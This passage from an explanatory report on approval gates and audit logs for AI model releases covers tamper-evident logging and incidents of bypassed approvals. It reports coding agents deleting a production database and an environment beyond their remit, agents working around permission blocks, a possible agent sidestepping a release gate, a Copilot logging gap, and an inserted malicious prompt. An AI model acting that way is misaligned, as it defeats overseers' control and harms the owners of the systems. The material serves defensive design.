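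In the most direct test, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to run the flagged step from each of 40 sampled events three times, twice on the code from before the change and once on the code from after it. If the first two outputs matched and the third differed, DVC would have reused a wrong result. For only three events, all three runs finished and the first two outputs matched. The third output differed in one of them, which involved a model that predicts which customers will leave. Someone had added 13 input features to an undeclared settings file, so DVC would have kept the old training table.

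Three events are far too few to estimate a rate. Thirty-two events did not run properly, often because they were missing a file or software package that the project had never declared. In four others, the same code gave different outputs on two runs. This can break the assumption that a check always reaches the same decision from the same inputs, unless the policy allows for random variation, for example by averaging several runs.

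### Rerunning a sample of checks

An organisation can look for undeclared dependencies by rerunning a random sample of the checks it would otherwise reuse and comparing the new results with the stored ones. Suppose the bank reruns a fraction ρ of its reused checks, and a faulty declaration produces one stale result in each of n releases. The chance of missing the fault in one release is 1 − ρ, so the chance of missing it in all n is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With a 10 per cent sample, the bank would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing the fault after 10 releases, and would need 29 releases to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

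This calculation assumes that a rerun always reveals the fault. In the audit, only 35 per cent of the flagged changes plausibly altered the output. If the same holds at the bank, each release has a 3.5 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of missing it for 10 releases rises to 0.965¹⁰, or about 70 per cent. With monthly releases, the bank may miss the fault for a year.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also simulated this sampling on the real project histories, assuming that every stale input changes the output. If a team reran 10 per cent of reused steps and declared each missing dependency it found, the number of commits with stale results fell by only 22 per cent, because developers kept adding new files with new undeclared dependencies. If the team instead took the first discovery as a sign that its declarations were unreliable and switched to tracing imports automatically, the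 number fell by 55 per cent. Tracing imports from the start reduced it by 87 per cent.

### From public projects to companies

Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments. Only 22 of the 714 had at least five stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Among those 22, stale results appeared in 3.0 per cent of commits, close to the overall figure, but the margin of error runs from 0.6 to 10.3 per cent. A bank with a dedicated engineering team might declare its inputs more carefully, but it might also have a much larger pipeline, with more places to forget one. Projects with at least five steps did have a higher rate, 4.8 per cent.

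The 3.3 per cent also can't be read as the share of releases that go out on stale evidence, because it was measured on commits. Most commits are small saved changes that nobody meant to deploy, and a company that reuses test results during development may still run every test again before a major release. On the other hand, the figure may be too low for companies, because the analysis misses files that a program finds only while running and data stored outside the project, both of which are probably common there.

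Public histories also contain nothing about deliberate manipulation. They can show that someone forgot to list a script, but not how often a team under pressure signs its own test results or submits a high-risk system as low-risk. The first part of the experiment shows that a gate can stop these manipulations, but neither part measures how often anyone tries them.

### Designs that nobody has run

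Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a control system for high-risk generative AI that requires a signed manifest for each release. The manifest covers the model, its prompt, its tools and the routing of requests, so changing the system prompt would require a new approval. It also lists unresolved problems, has an expiry date, and sets a risk limit for each area, such as cyberattacks. The gate opens only if the signature is valid, the manifest hasn't expired, no blocking problem remains, every readiness check has passed, and each measured risk is within its limit. The prototype is unconnected, but the experiment is still further along than much of the field.

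Eslamimehr proves that making any of these conditions worse can never turn a refusal into an approval. This is useful because a gate based on a weighted average could let a good score in one area make up for a dangerous one in another. But the proof covers only the rule as written, and Eslamimehr states that the signing, access, review and rollback services are specified interfaces rather than deployed systems. The paper's experiment sent 840 requests to ten existing language models to compare how they handle harmful and harmless questions, so it did not test whether the release gate works. Kainan and Hershman describe a way to record which AI agent sessions contributed to a code change. This could help the bank fill in the list of authors, but they also do not report the system in operation.

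Many of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed are likewise proposals or prototypes. Several describe gates whose requirements depend on a model's risk, or gates that quarantine or revoke models that break a rule. The review excluded position papers without primary evidence, so the share of untested designs in the wider literature is probably higher. It is somewhat uncertain which papers belonged in the review, since the two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their initial agreement on the full texts was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

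Many projects may also lack the evidence these gates would check. Nirujan and colleagues cite work by Foalem and colleagues (2025) on 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. The developers mostly logged training metrics and settings, and rarely saved fairness measures or privacy settings. A gate that required a signed fairness result would block many of these projects until their developers began to record one.

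## Audit logs: how they are built and what they can prove

An *audit log* is a running record of who did what and when, which people can consult if they question a gate's decision later. If an applicant rejected by a bank's AI system complains a year later, the bank will need the log to show which version of the system scored the application, who had approved that version and under what policy. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the log since the bank wrote it, but not that the bank recorded everything.

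### What to record for each transition

Clark and Wilson wanted each log entry to hold enough detail to reconstruct the operation. For a stage change, that means recording all the information the gate used to allow or refuse the change. The table shows the bank's entry for version 7 beside the entry for a refusal the next day, when the pipeline tried to release version 8 under version 7's approval.

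| Field | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,117 | 4,121 |
| Time (UTC) | 9 March 2026, 10:04:12 | 10 March 2026, 15:31:40 |
| Digest of the bundle | 3fa9…c1 | b07e…52 |
| Old stage | Staging | Staging |
| Requested stage | Production | Production |
| Requester | Dana, through the pipeline's service account | Dana, through the pipeline's service account |
| Approvers | Ravi, reviewer, for 3fa9…c1 | None for this digest |
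| Evidence | Digest of the signed test attestation | Digest of the signed test attestation |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
| Emergency override | No | No |
| Outcome | Allowed | Refused: no matching approval |

The policy version matters when rules change. If the bank starts requiring two approvals in April, an auditor who reads the March entry without the policy version might conclude that version 7 went live without a required approval. Refusals belong in the log because repeated refusals may mean that someone is looking for a way past the gate, or that a pipeline is broken and staff will soon be tempted to bypass it.

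General-purpose cloud logs don't contain all these fields. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records who made a request, when, from which internet address and with what parameters. AWS's sample entry for creating a model in SageMaker identifies the software image as "kmeans:latest", a name that could point to a different image a week later, and has no field for an approver. SageMaker's registry keeps its own history of stage and approval changes, according to AWS, so an investigator might have to combine that history with the CloudTrail logs. CloudTrail's files also list events in no particular order. It is simpler for the gate to write one complete, numbered entry when it allows or blocks a change.

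If AI agents wrote part of the bundle, the entry can also point to a record of their work. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that refers to each agent session's log by its digest and location. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner, but the field for human reviewers is optional. A bank that adopted the format would want its policy to require both. The format also has separate fields for the model the agent's software requested and the model it got, which can differ.

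### Hash chains

Anyone who can edit a plain log file can remove their own name from it. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible by linking each entry to the one before. (*Hash* is another word for digest, and a hash function is the procedure that computes one.) If H is the hash function, the link for entry j is

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j).

Changing entry 4,117 changes its link and every later one. But an intruder who controls the whole file can simply recompute all the links. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, prevented this with a secret key that changes after every entry:

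1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key Aⱼ to compute a code over the link Yⱼ. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over after entry 4,117 finds only the key for entry 4,118. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge codes for earlier entries. The trusted machine has A₀ and can recompute every key from it to check the log.

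Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a takeover, the intruder controls what the machine logs. Their method also can't stop anyone from deleting entries, but it ensures that the trusted machine will detect the deletion when the two machines next communicate. They noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection could avoid this problem by sending each entry away as soon as it was written. The bank's gate has such a connection, so it should do this. The chain would then mainly guard against tampering by whoever runs the machine that receives the entries.

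CloudTrail uses a similar chain. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly file that lists the last hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous hourly file's signature. AWS's checking tool works backwards through these files. If one is missing or invalid, the tool reports the period it cannot validate. An administrator who deleted an afternoon's records would therefore leave a visible gap, but the records would be gone.

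### Proving that one entry is present

Checking a chain is slow because it means going through every entry between two known points. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving the presence of one random event in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes. It arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers the two below it. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

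```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4       h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The logging software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing any entry would change the root.

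Suppose version 7's transition is the third entry in the log. Ravi has a copy of the entry and the signed root, and wants to confirm that the log contains the entry. The operator sends him the hashes h4, h12 and h5678.

1. Ravi computes h3 from his copy of the entry.
2. He combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. He combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. He combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

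If they match, the entry is in the log exactly as Ravi has it. He needed three hashes and never saw the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one level, and so one more hash to the proof. The proof for a log of N entries therefore takes about log₂ N hashes (Cox, 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*). For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

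### Checking that the log only grows

The operator could still sign one root on Monday, change an old entry and sign a new root on Tuesday. A *consistency proof* rules this out by showing that the older log is the beginning of the newer one.

Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes h1234 with h56 and gets the old root. The auditor then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and gets the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered entry 2, h1234 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

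The best-known use of these proofs is in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original design in an experimental specification, which a later one has replaced. Anyone can check that a log contains a given certificate and that nothing already in the log has been changed or removed.

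An operator can still pass all these checks while keeping two logs. The operator could show Ravi a log in which the gate refused version 8, and show the auditor another in which the gate allowed it with a valid approval. Each log has its own root and correct proofs, so Ravi and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing roots. Cox points out that the operator would have to maintain both versions forever, because each reader expects future logs to include what they have already seen. This makes eventual discovery more likely, but discovery could take years.

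*Witnesses* make the comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that signs a root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to prove that a log only grows, but it takes several to catch an operator who shows different logs to different people.

The more witness signatures readers demand, the more witnesses the operator has to corrupt to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose the bank's log has five witnesses, and Ravi and the auditor accept a root only if three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. An honest witness would refuse to do that, so the operator has to corrupt a witness, but only one. If readers demand four signatures, the two roots need eight, and the operator has to corrupt three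 witnesses.

Witnesses also have to be independent of each other. The network that transparency.dev describes had 15 witness devices with different custodians, but one team operated it, and transparency.dev wants more organisations to run their own. The second version of Sigstore's public log of software signatures came out without built-in witnesses, but Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said they would be added soon. A bank is unlikely to find volunteers to witness its internal log, but its outside auditor or another department could do it. They would need to see only roots and proofs, not the entries.

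### Events that never reached the log

Witnesses do not check the contents of entries, and a log with valid proofs can still be missing events. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event submits it correctly. Every hash will still match if a colleague of Dana's replaces the weights in storage and nothing sends that event to the log.

Microsoft's audit log normally shows which files Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, opened for a user. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that some files were missing from the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could keep a file out of the log by asking Copilot to summarise it without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the log recording it. The same gap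 could also occur by accident, which is how Korman found it.

Pistachio describes the log as empty in these cases. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports more precisely that Microsoft recorded the conversation but left out the name of the file. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request, and the log listed the files. According to Pistachio, Microsoft gave the flaw no CVE number and did not plan to notify customers, and another researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Customers checking their logs for that period would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

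A second gap affected actual stage changes. Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build AI agents and publish them to users. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025, publishing an agent left no entry in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed it as a logged event. Sharing an agent, changing how its users log in, and changing its detailed logging settings also left no entries. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, turned off detailed logging, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously. The company's security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations.

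Microsoft fixed all four by early October. In November, Datadog found that log entries for two of them, the changes to login and to detailed logging, had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft prepared another fix but reported in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the remaining problem. Datadog had found the gaps with a test that any customer could copy. Its researchers created an agent, carried out each documented action, waited 24 hours and looked for the entries. The bank could run the same test on its own gate after every software update, and include a request that the gate should refuse. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that internal auditors test whether logs capture the relevant activity.

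Some gaps in the logs result from deliberate default settings. By default, CloudTrail logs *management events*, such as creating an endpoint or changing a model's stage, but not *data events*, such as reading or writing a stored file. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers have to turn on data events and pay extra for them. This default is reasonable for most files because data events are often very numerous, but it means someone could replace the weights in the folder that holds version 7 without leaving a log entry. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends turning on data events for storage that contains sensitive or business-critical data, which should include approved models.

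Calls to a SageMaker endpoint are data events too. Even when a customer logs them, AWS leaves out the request parameters, so the bank would need its own record of which version scored each application.

A method used for website certificates could make it harder to skip logging a transition. Under the design by Laurie and colleagues, a log returns a signed promise to include each certificate it receives, and browsers reject certificates without one. The bank's server could similarly refuse to load any model without proof that its transition is in the log. This would cover every model that the server loads, but not a loan officer who consults staging scores.

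### Comparing what is running with what was approved

*Reconciliation* looks for missing entries from the other end. It starts with the models that are running and checks whether each has an approval. A scheduled job could do it like this:

1. List every server that scores applications. The job should get this list from the cloud provider, since the registry may not include a server that someone set up informally.
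2. Get the digest of the bundle that each server has loaded, including its configuration.
3. Find the latest allowed transition for that digest in the log, and confirm that it put the bundle into production and that nobody has since withdrawn it.
4. Alert someone if there is no such transition.

The more often the job runs, the sooner it detects a swapped file or an edited cut-off. Suppose someone replaces version 7 at a random time, and the bank's 400 daily applications arrive evenly around the clock.

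| | Hourly run | Daily run |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the job detects the change | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Longest time | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Applications scored by then, on average | About 8 | 200 |
| Applications scored by then, at most | About 17 | 400 |
| Chance of catching a swap that lasts only 20 minutes | 1 in 3 | 1 in 72 |

The last row shows the weakness of checking only what is running at one moment. Someone who knows the schedule is even more likely to escape detection if they swap the model just after a run and restore it before the next. Running the job at unpredictable times makes this riskier for the attacker. An even better defense is to have each server report the digest of every model it loads to the log, so that the job can check everything loaded since the previous run. An attacker who controls a server could make it send a false digest, so a program outside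 the server should collect the digests if possible.

Reconciliation can also reveal the opposite mismatch, in which the log shows that version 7 went into production but one server still runs version 6. The cause is usually a failed installation, not an attack, but the server is still scoring applicants with a model the bank has retired.

### Who keeps the log and who reads it

The people whose actions appear in the log shouldn't be able to edit it. The bank can keep the log in a separate cloud account, run by staff who have no rights over the registry. The gate's service account needs permission only to add entries. AWS notes that customers can set separate permissions for CloudTrail's logs and its hourly hash files because the two are stored in different folders. An attacker can start by turning off logging, as in Datadog's scenario, so turning it off should trigger an alert from a system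 that the logging administrator doesn't control.

How long to keep entries depends on when someone might need them. CloudTrail's free history covers only the last 90 days of management events, and keeping them longer requires extra setup. If version 7 runs for two years, the record of its approval will disappear from that history long before the model is retired. A sensible minimum for transition records is the model's whole time in use plus the period in which applicants can complain. These records are small, so storing them costs little.

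Keeping detailed records of individual users forever is harder to justify, since they may contain personal data. Office 365 for IT Pros also warns that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that the logs show Copilot opened. Crosby and Wallach's design lets an operator delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted no others.

A complete entry may still not identify who acted. In AWS's sample entries, the user is called "intern". If three interns share that login, the log can't show which of them created the endpoint. Even more people can act through a single service account, so the entry for version 7 names both Dana and the account. Similarly, when Copilot opens a file, Microsoft's log records this as Copilot activity on behalf of a user, not as the user opening it directly.

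Finally, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. SageMaker can send a notification whenever a model's stage or approval changes, but the notification has to reach someone other than the person who made the change. The bank's hourly reconciliation also depends on someone reading its alerts promptly. If an engineer checks the alert mailbox only at nine each morning, the hourly runs are no better than one daily run at 8:50. Too many false alarms have a similar effect, because staff learn to ignore them. The bank could test this by occasionally creating a harmless mismatch and timing the response.

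### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so the bank's model would qualify if it scored applicants in the EU.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it may pose a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". That term roughly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Replacing version 6 with version 7 could be a substantial modification, depending on what the original assessment allowed for.

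Article 19 requires the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the *deployer*, who uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

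These duties are less specific than the bank's transition record. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention approvals, digests or tamper evidence. A provider could probably satisfy it with a log that shows how the model behaved but not who released it.

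The duties were due to apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also moved the date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A bank that relies on CloudTrail's default history will need to change its setup by December 2027, because that history lasts only 90 days and omits calls to the scoring endpoint.

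## Incidents in which a required approval was missed or bypassed

Companies rarely publish their logs of stage changes, so outsiders usually learn about missed approvals from users, employees and journalists. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft and xAI each released unapproved versions of an AI system to the public twice. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a Replit user's production database, and the Financial Times reported that another agent had caused an outage at Amazon, which blames user error. Neither of these two incidents involved a stage change, but an agent that operates a deployment pipeline could cause an unauthorised one in a similar way.

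### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that models above certain capability thresholds needed a review before first release or deployment in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through this process.

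In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India, one of whom complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum that November (Fortune, 2023). The possible lack of approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke to the New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald). He said that some OpenAI employees believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

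Microsoft's account of the India tests changed. According to Semafor, Microsoft told reporters in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. In June 2024, its spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the safety board. Two months later, Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. They asked OpenAI to list every time one of its products had bypassed safety protocols.

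The New Yorker returned to the case in April 2026. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises its account, in which OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The summary places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker article, but the congressional letter shows that it came at least 20 months earlier. According to the summary, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff.

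Microsoft could evidently run the model without the safety board's approval, because the approval was a rule between two companies and nothing in the servers enforced it. If the servers had required an attestation signed by the safety board for that exact version, they would not have loaded the model, although Microsoft ran the servers and could have turned the check off. OpenAI would have had more control if it had encrypted the weights and kept the key until the safety board decided, but that is difficult when the model is trained on Microsoft's computers. The policy also needs to state that a limited test on real users counts as a deployment. Otherwise a product team may believe in good faith that it doesn't need approval yet.

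An easier measure would have been a log of approvals that OpenAI's directors could read directly. They seem to have depended on Altman for this information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists the India test among the things Altman failed to tell them. McCauley also testified, according to Courthouse News, that Altman once told the directors the safety board had reviewed three model variants when it had reviewed only one.

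### A model published without its safety test

Microsoft missed a required approval again in April 2024, this time apparently through forgetfulness. Its policy required the Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. A research group in Beijing published an open model, WizardLM-2, and Microsoft removed it hours later. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes the team's explanation that it had "accidentally missed" the safety test.

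A software gate is well suited to preventing this kind of mistake. If Microsoft had allowed only a service account to publish models in its name, and that account had rejected any model without the safety board's approval, the researchers' upload would have failed and reminded them of the test. The company caught the error quickly, but anyone who had downloaded the weights by then could keep them.

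### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. He thought the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users read the prompt.

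Letting users read the prompt helped xAI detect the change, but only after the new instruction had affected the answers people received. The employee could apparently edit the live prompt alone, so either xAI had no approval gate for prompt changes or the edit didn't go through it.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and for several hours Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. xAI confirmed the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time there was a review process, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to a company statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they bypassed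 the review.

The missing name matters because only xAI's word supports the claim that nobody had approved the change. Platformer points out that Musk often shared similar claims about South Africa. That doesn't show that he had any part in the change, but outsiders can't tell whether the employee evaded review or followed an instruction that the company later regretted. A signed approval record, checked by an outside auditor, could settle the question.

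Editing a system prompt is a tempting way to bypass an approval gate because the change takes effect immediately, without retraining. If somebody edited Grok's live prompt directly in May, a digest check covering both the prompt and the weights would have stopped the server from using the new text. Hourly reconciliation would have found the edit at its next run.

xAI promised further checks on employees' edits, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the public would be able to comment on every change. A published prompt is better evidence than asking Grok for its instructions, since a chatbot can make up an answer. However, publication alone doesn't prove that the servers use the published text. Someone who edits the live prompt directly,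 as may have happened in May, would leave the copy on GitHub unchanged. xAI could have its servers load the prompt from the published file, which would keep the two the same in normal operation. Outsiders would still need an auditor with access to the servers to confirm it.

### The Cost Explorer outage

Kiro, a coding tool from AWS, includes an *agent*, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused the outage, and Amazon disputed this the next day.

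The newspaper's report relied on four Amazon employees, according to the technology news site The Stack. One senior employee described two outages in which engineers had let an agent fix a problem without supervision, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes the report as saying that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

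Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon reported no customer inquiries about the outage and called the claim of a second one "entirely false". According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

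The two accounts differ on whether to blame the AI, but they are compatible on access control. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro did the damage, Kiro was acting with the engineer's permissions. Amazon also announced that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", so this kind of access presumably didn't require a second person's approval before. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, which is a reason to fix the role regardless of who or what uses it.

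By default, Kiro asks its user for permission before taking any action. This differs from separation of duties because the user who gives permission also assigned the task and wants it finished. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take. A role with narrower permissions would have limited the damage however the user had configured Kiro, and requiring a colleague's approval might have stopped the change if the colleague had read it carefully. The Stack notes that Amazon did not explain who counts as a "peer" or whether the new rule covers an agent's access to production.

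### The Replit deletion and an over-broad token

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want, deleted a user's production database. No model changed stage in this incident, but a simple access control would have prevented the deletion by limiting the agent's credentials to a development copy of the database. An instruction to leave production alone is a weaker control, because the agent can still delete the database if it fails to follow the instruction.

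A narrower credential would also have helped in a 2025 case that did involve a released AI product. Someone inserted a malicious prompt into Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. TechTarget reports that AWS traced this to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the project's automated build settings. The token granted more permissions than the build needed, which allowed an outsider to change what AWS shipped.

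### Separate identities for agents

Suppose Mei, an engineer at the bank, is allowed to restart and reconfigure the servers that score loan applications. She asks an agent to find out why they are slow, and the agent runs under her login. The task only requires reading performance data, but the agent can do anything Mei can, including replacing the configuration file that holds the loan cut-off. The log will record its actions as hers. If Ravi ran an agent under his own login, it might be able to approve versions in his name.

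The bank can avoid this by giving each agent its own service account with only the permissions its task requires. Mei's agent could read logs, test a fix on a copy of the server and submit the fix to the deployment pipeline. A colleague would review the fix before the pipeline installed it. The account's credentials could expire when the task ends, so neither the agent nor a thief could use them later.

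As with any pipeline job, the gate should also check the rights of the person who started the agent. Otherwise, the agent can become a confused deputy, making changes that person isn't allowed to make. When the gate checks for self-approval, it should treat the agent's changes as that person's own.

Approval needs stricter controls. The bank could keep Ravi's signing key on a small device that he has to touch for each signature. An agent on his computer could then prepare an approval but not sign it.

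### How well agents work with fewer permissions

People give agents broad permissions partly because narrow ones get in the way. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much. They tested 12 coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that lets it run commands, on 89 command-line tasks. Every agent tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction:

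- *Control*: the agent has full administrator rights, can write to any file and can reach the whole internet.
- *Non-root*: the agent runs as an ordinary user, without administrator rights.
- *Strict*: in addition, the agent can reach only an approved list of internet domains, can write only to a small set of folders, and cannot gain further privileges.

The operating system enforced the restrictions, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent found out only when a command failed.

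Seven tasks became impossible at the strict level, because they required something that the restrictions forbid. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost. The further restrictions on files, privileges and internet access together accounted for only 1.8 points, which is encouraging for an organisation that already runs its agents as ordinary users.

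The averages do not show how much the agents differed. Across all 89 tasks, the strict level reduced the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 18.3 points and raised its cost by 21.4 per cent. The success rate of Grok 4.5 fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3 per cent. A company that chooses an agent by its score without restrictions could therefore pick one that is poorly suited to its own environment.

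The losses were also concentrated in certain tasks. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's sample solution still worked at the strict level, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. For the other 32, the sample solution failed, and Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new one that respected the restrictions. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. This suggests a simple test for the bank. Before giving an agent a narrow account, an engineer can run the existing scripts under it. If they work, the agent will probably manage too. If they fail, the engineer can adjust the permissions or write a script that needs fewer.

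Agents rarely gave up when the restrictions blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs by one agent on two tasks at the strict level, and found that nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent could not download it. Runs that hit the internet restriction had 10.5 refused connections on average.

Such persistence is useful for programming but can cause problems at a release gate. An agent whose request to release version 8 fails for lack of an approval may look for another way to get version 8 running, such as copying the file straight into production storage. The experiment did not test this, and the workarounds observed were mostly harmless. Still, the bank should assume that an agent will try other routes, and should deny its account access to all of them. The log will also contain more harmless refusals, making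 it harder to notice refusals that indicate an attack. Telling agents in advance what they may not do, and whom to ask, might reduce both problems.

*Permission Denied* measures how much restrictions hinder agents, but not how much damage they prevent. Its tasks all come from one benchmark and include compiling programs and training small models, rather than running a company's deployment pipeline. An agent that only runs tests and submits requests may be hindered less than the agents in the study, since it rarely needs administrator rights for that work.

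### Incidents that stay hidden

Most of these incidents became public because somebody outside the company noticed strange behaviour or somebody inside talked. Grok's answers in May 2025 were so out of place that users noticed within hours. The missing approval in India became public about a year and a half later, and only after an employee had left OpenAI. The Cost Explorer outage took about two months to reach the press, and might never have done so without anonymous sources. If a hospital employee raised the threshold at which a model alerts nurses, patients and journalists would be unlikely to find out. Incident reports therefore overrepresent famous companies and conspicuous failures.

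The people who describe the incidents also have something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, and xAI had reason to blame a single employee. Kokotajlo was campaigning for better protection of whistleblowers, and his account of the India test was partly second-hand. Microsoft's later admission supports his main point, making the India test the best established of the disputed cases. Full technical accounts could help, but AWS publishes only about one post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

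These reports also omit the attempts that a gate blocked. Suppose one company's gate stops 99 unapproved releases and misses one, while another company has no gate and makes one unapproved release. Outsiders see one incident at each. To compare the two, they would need to know how many stage changes each company requested, refused and allowed through emergency overrides. None of the companies in these incidents has published those figures for the systems involved.

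## Studies of whether reviewers catch bad changes

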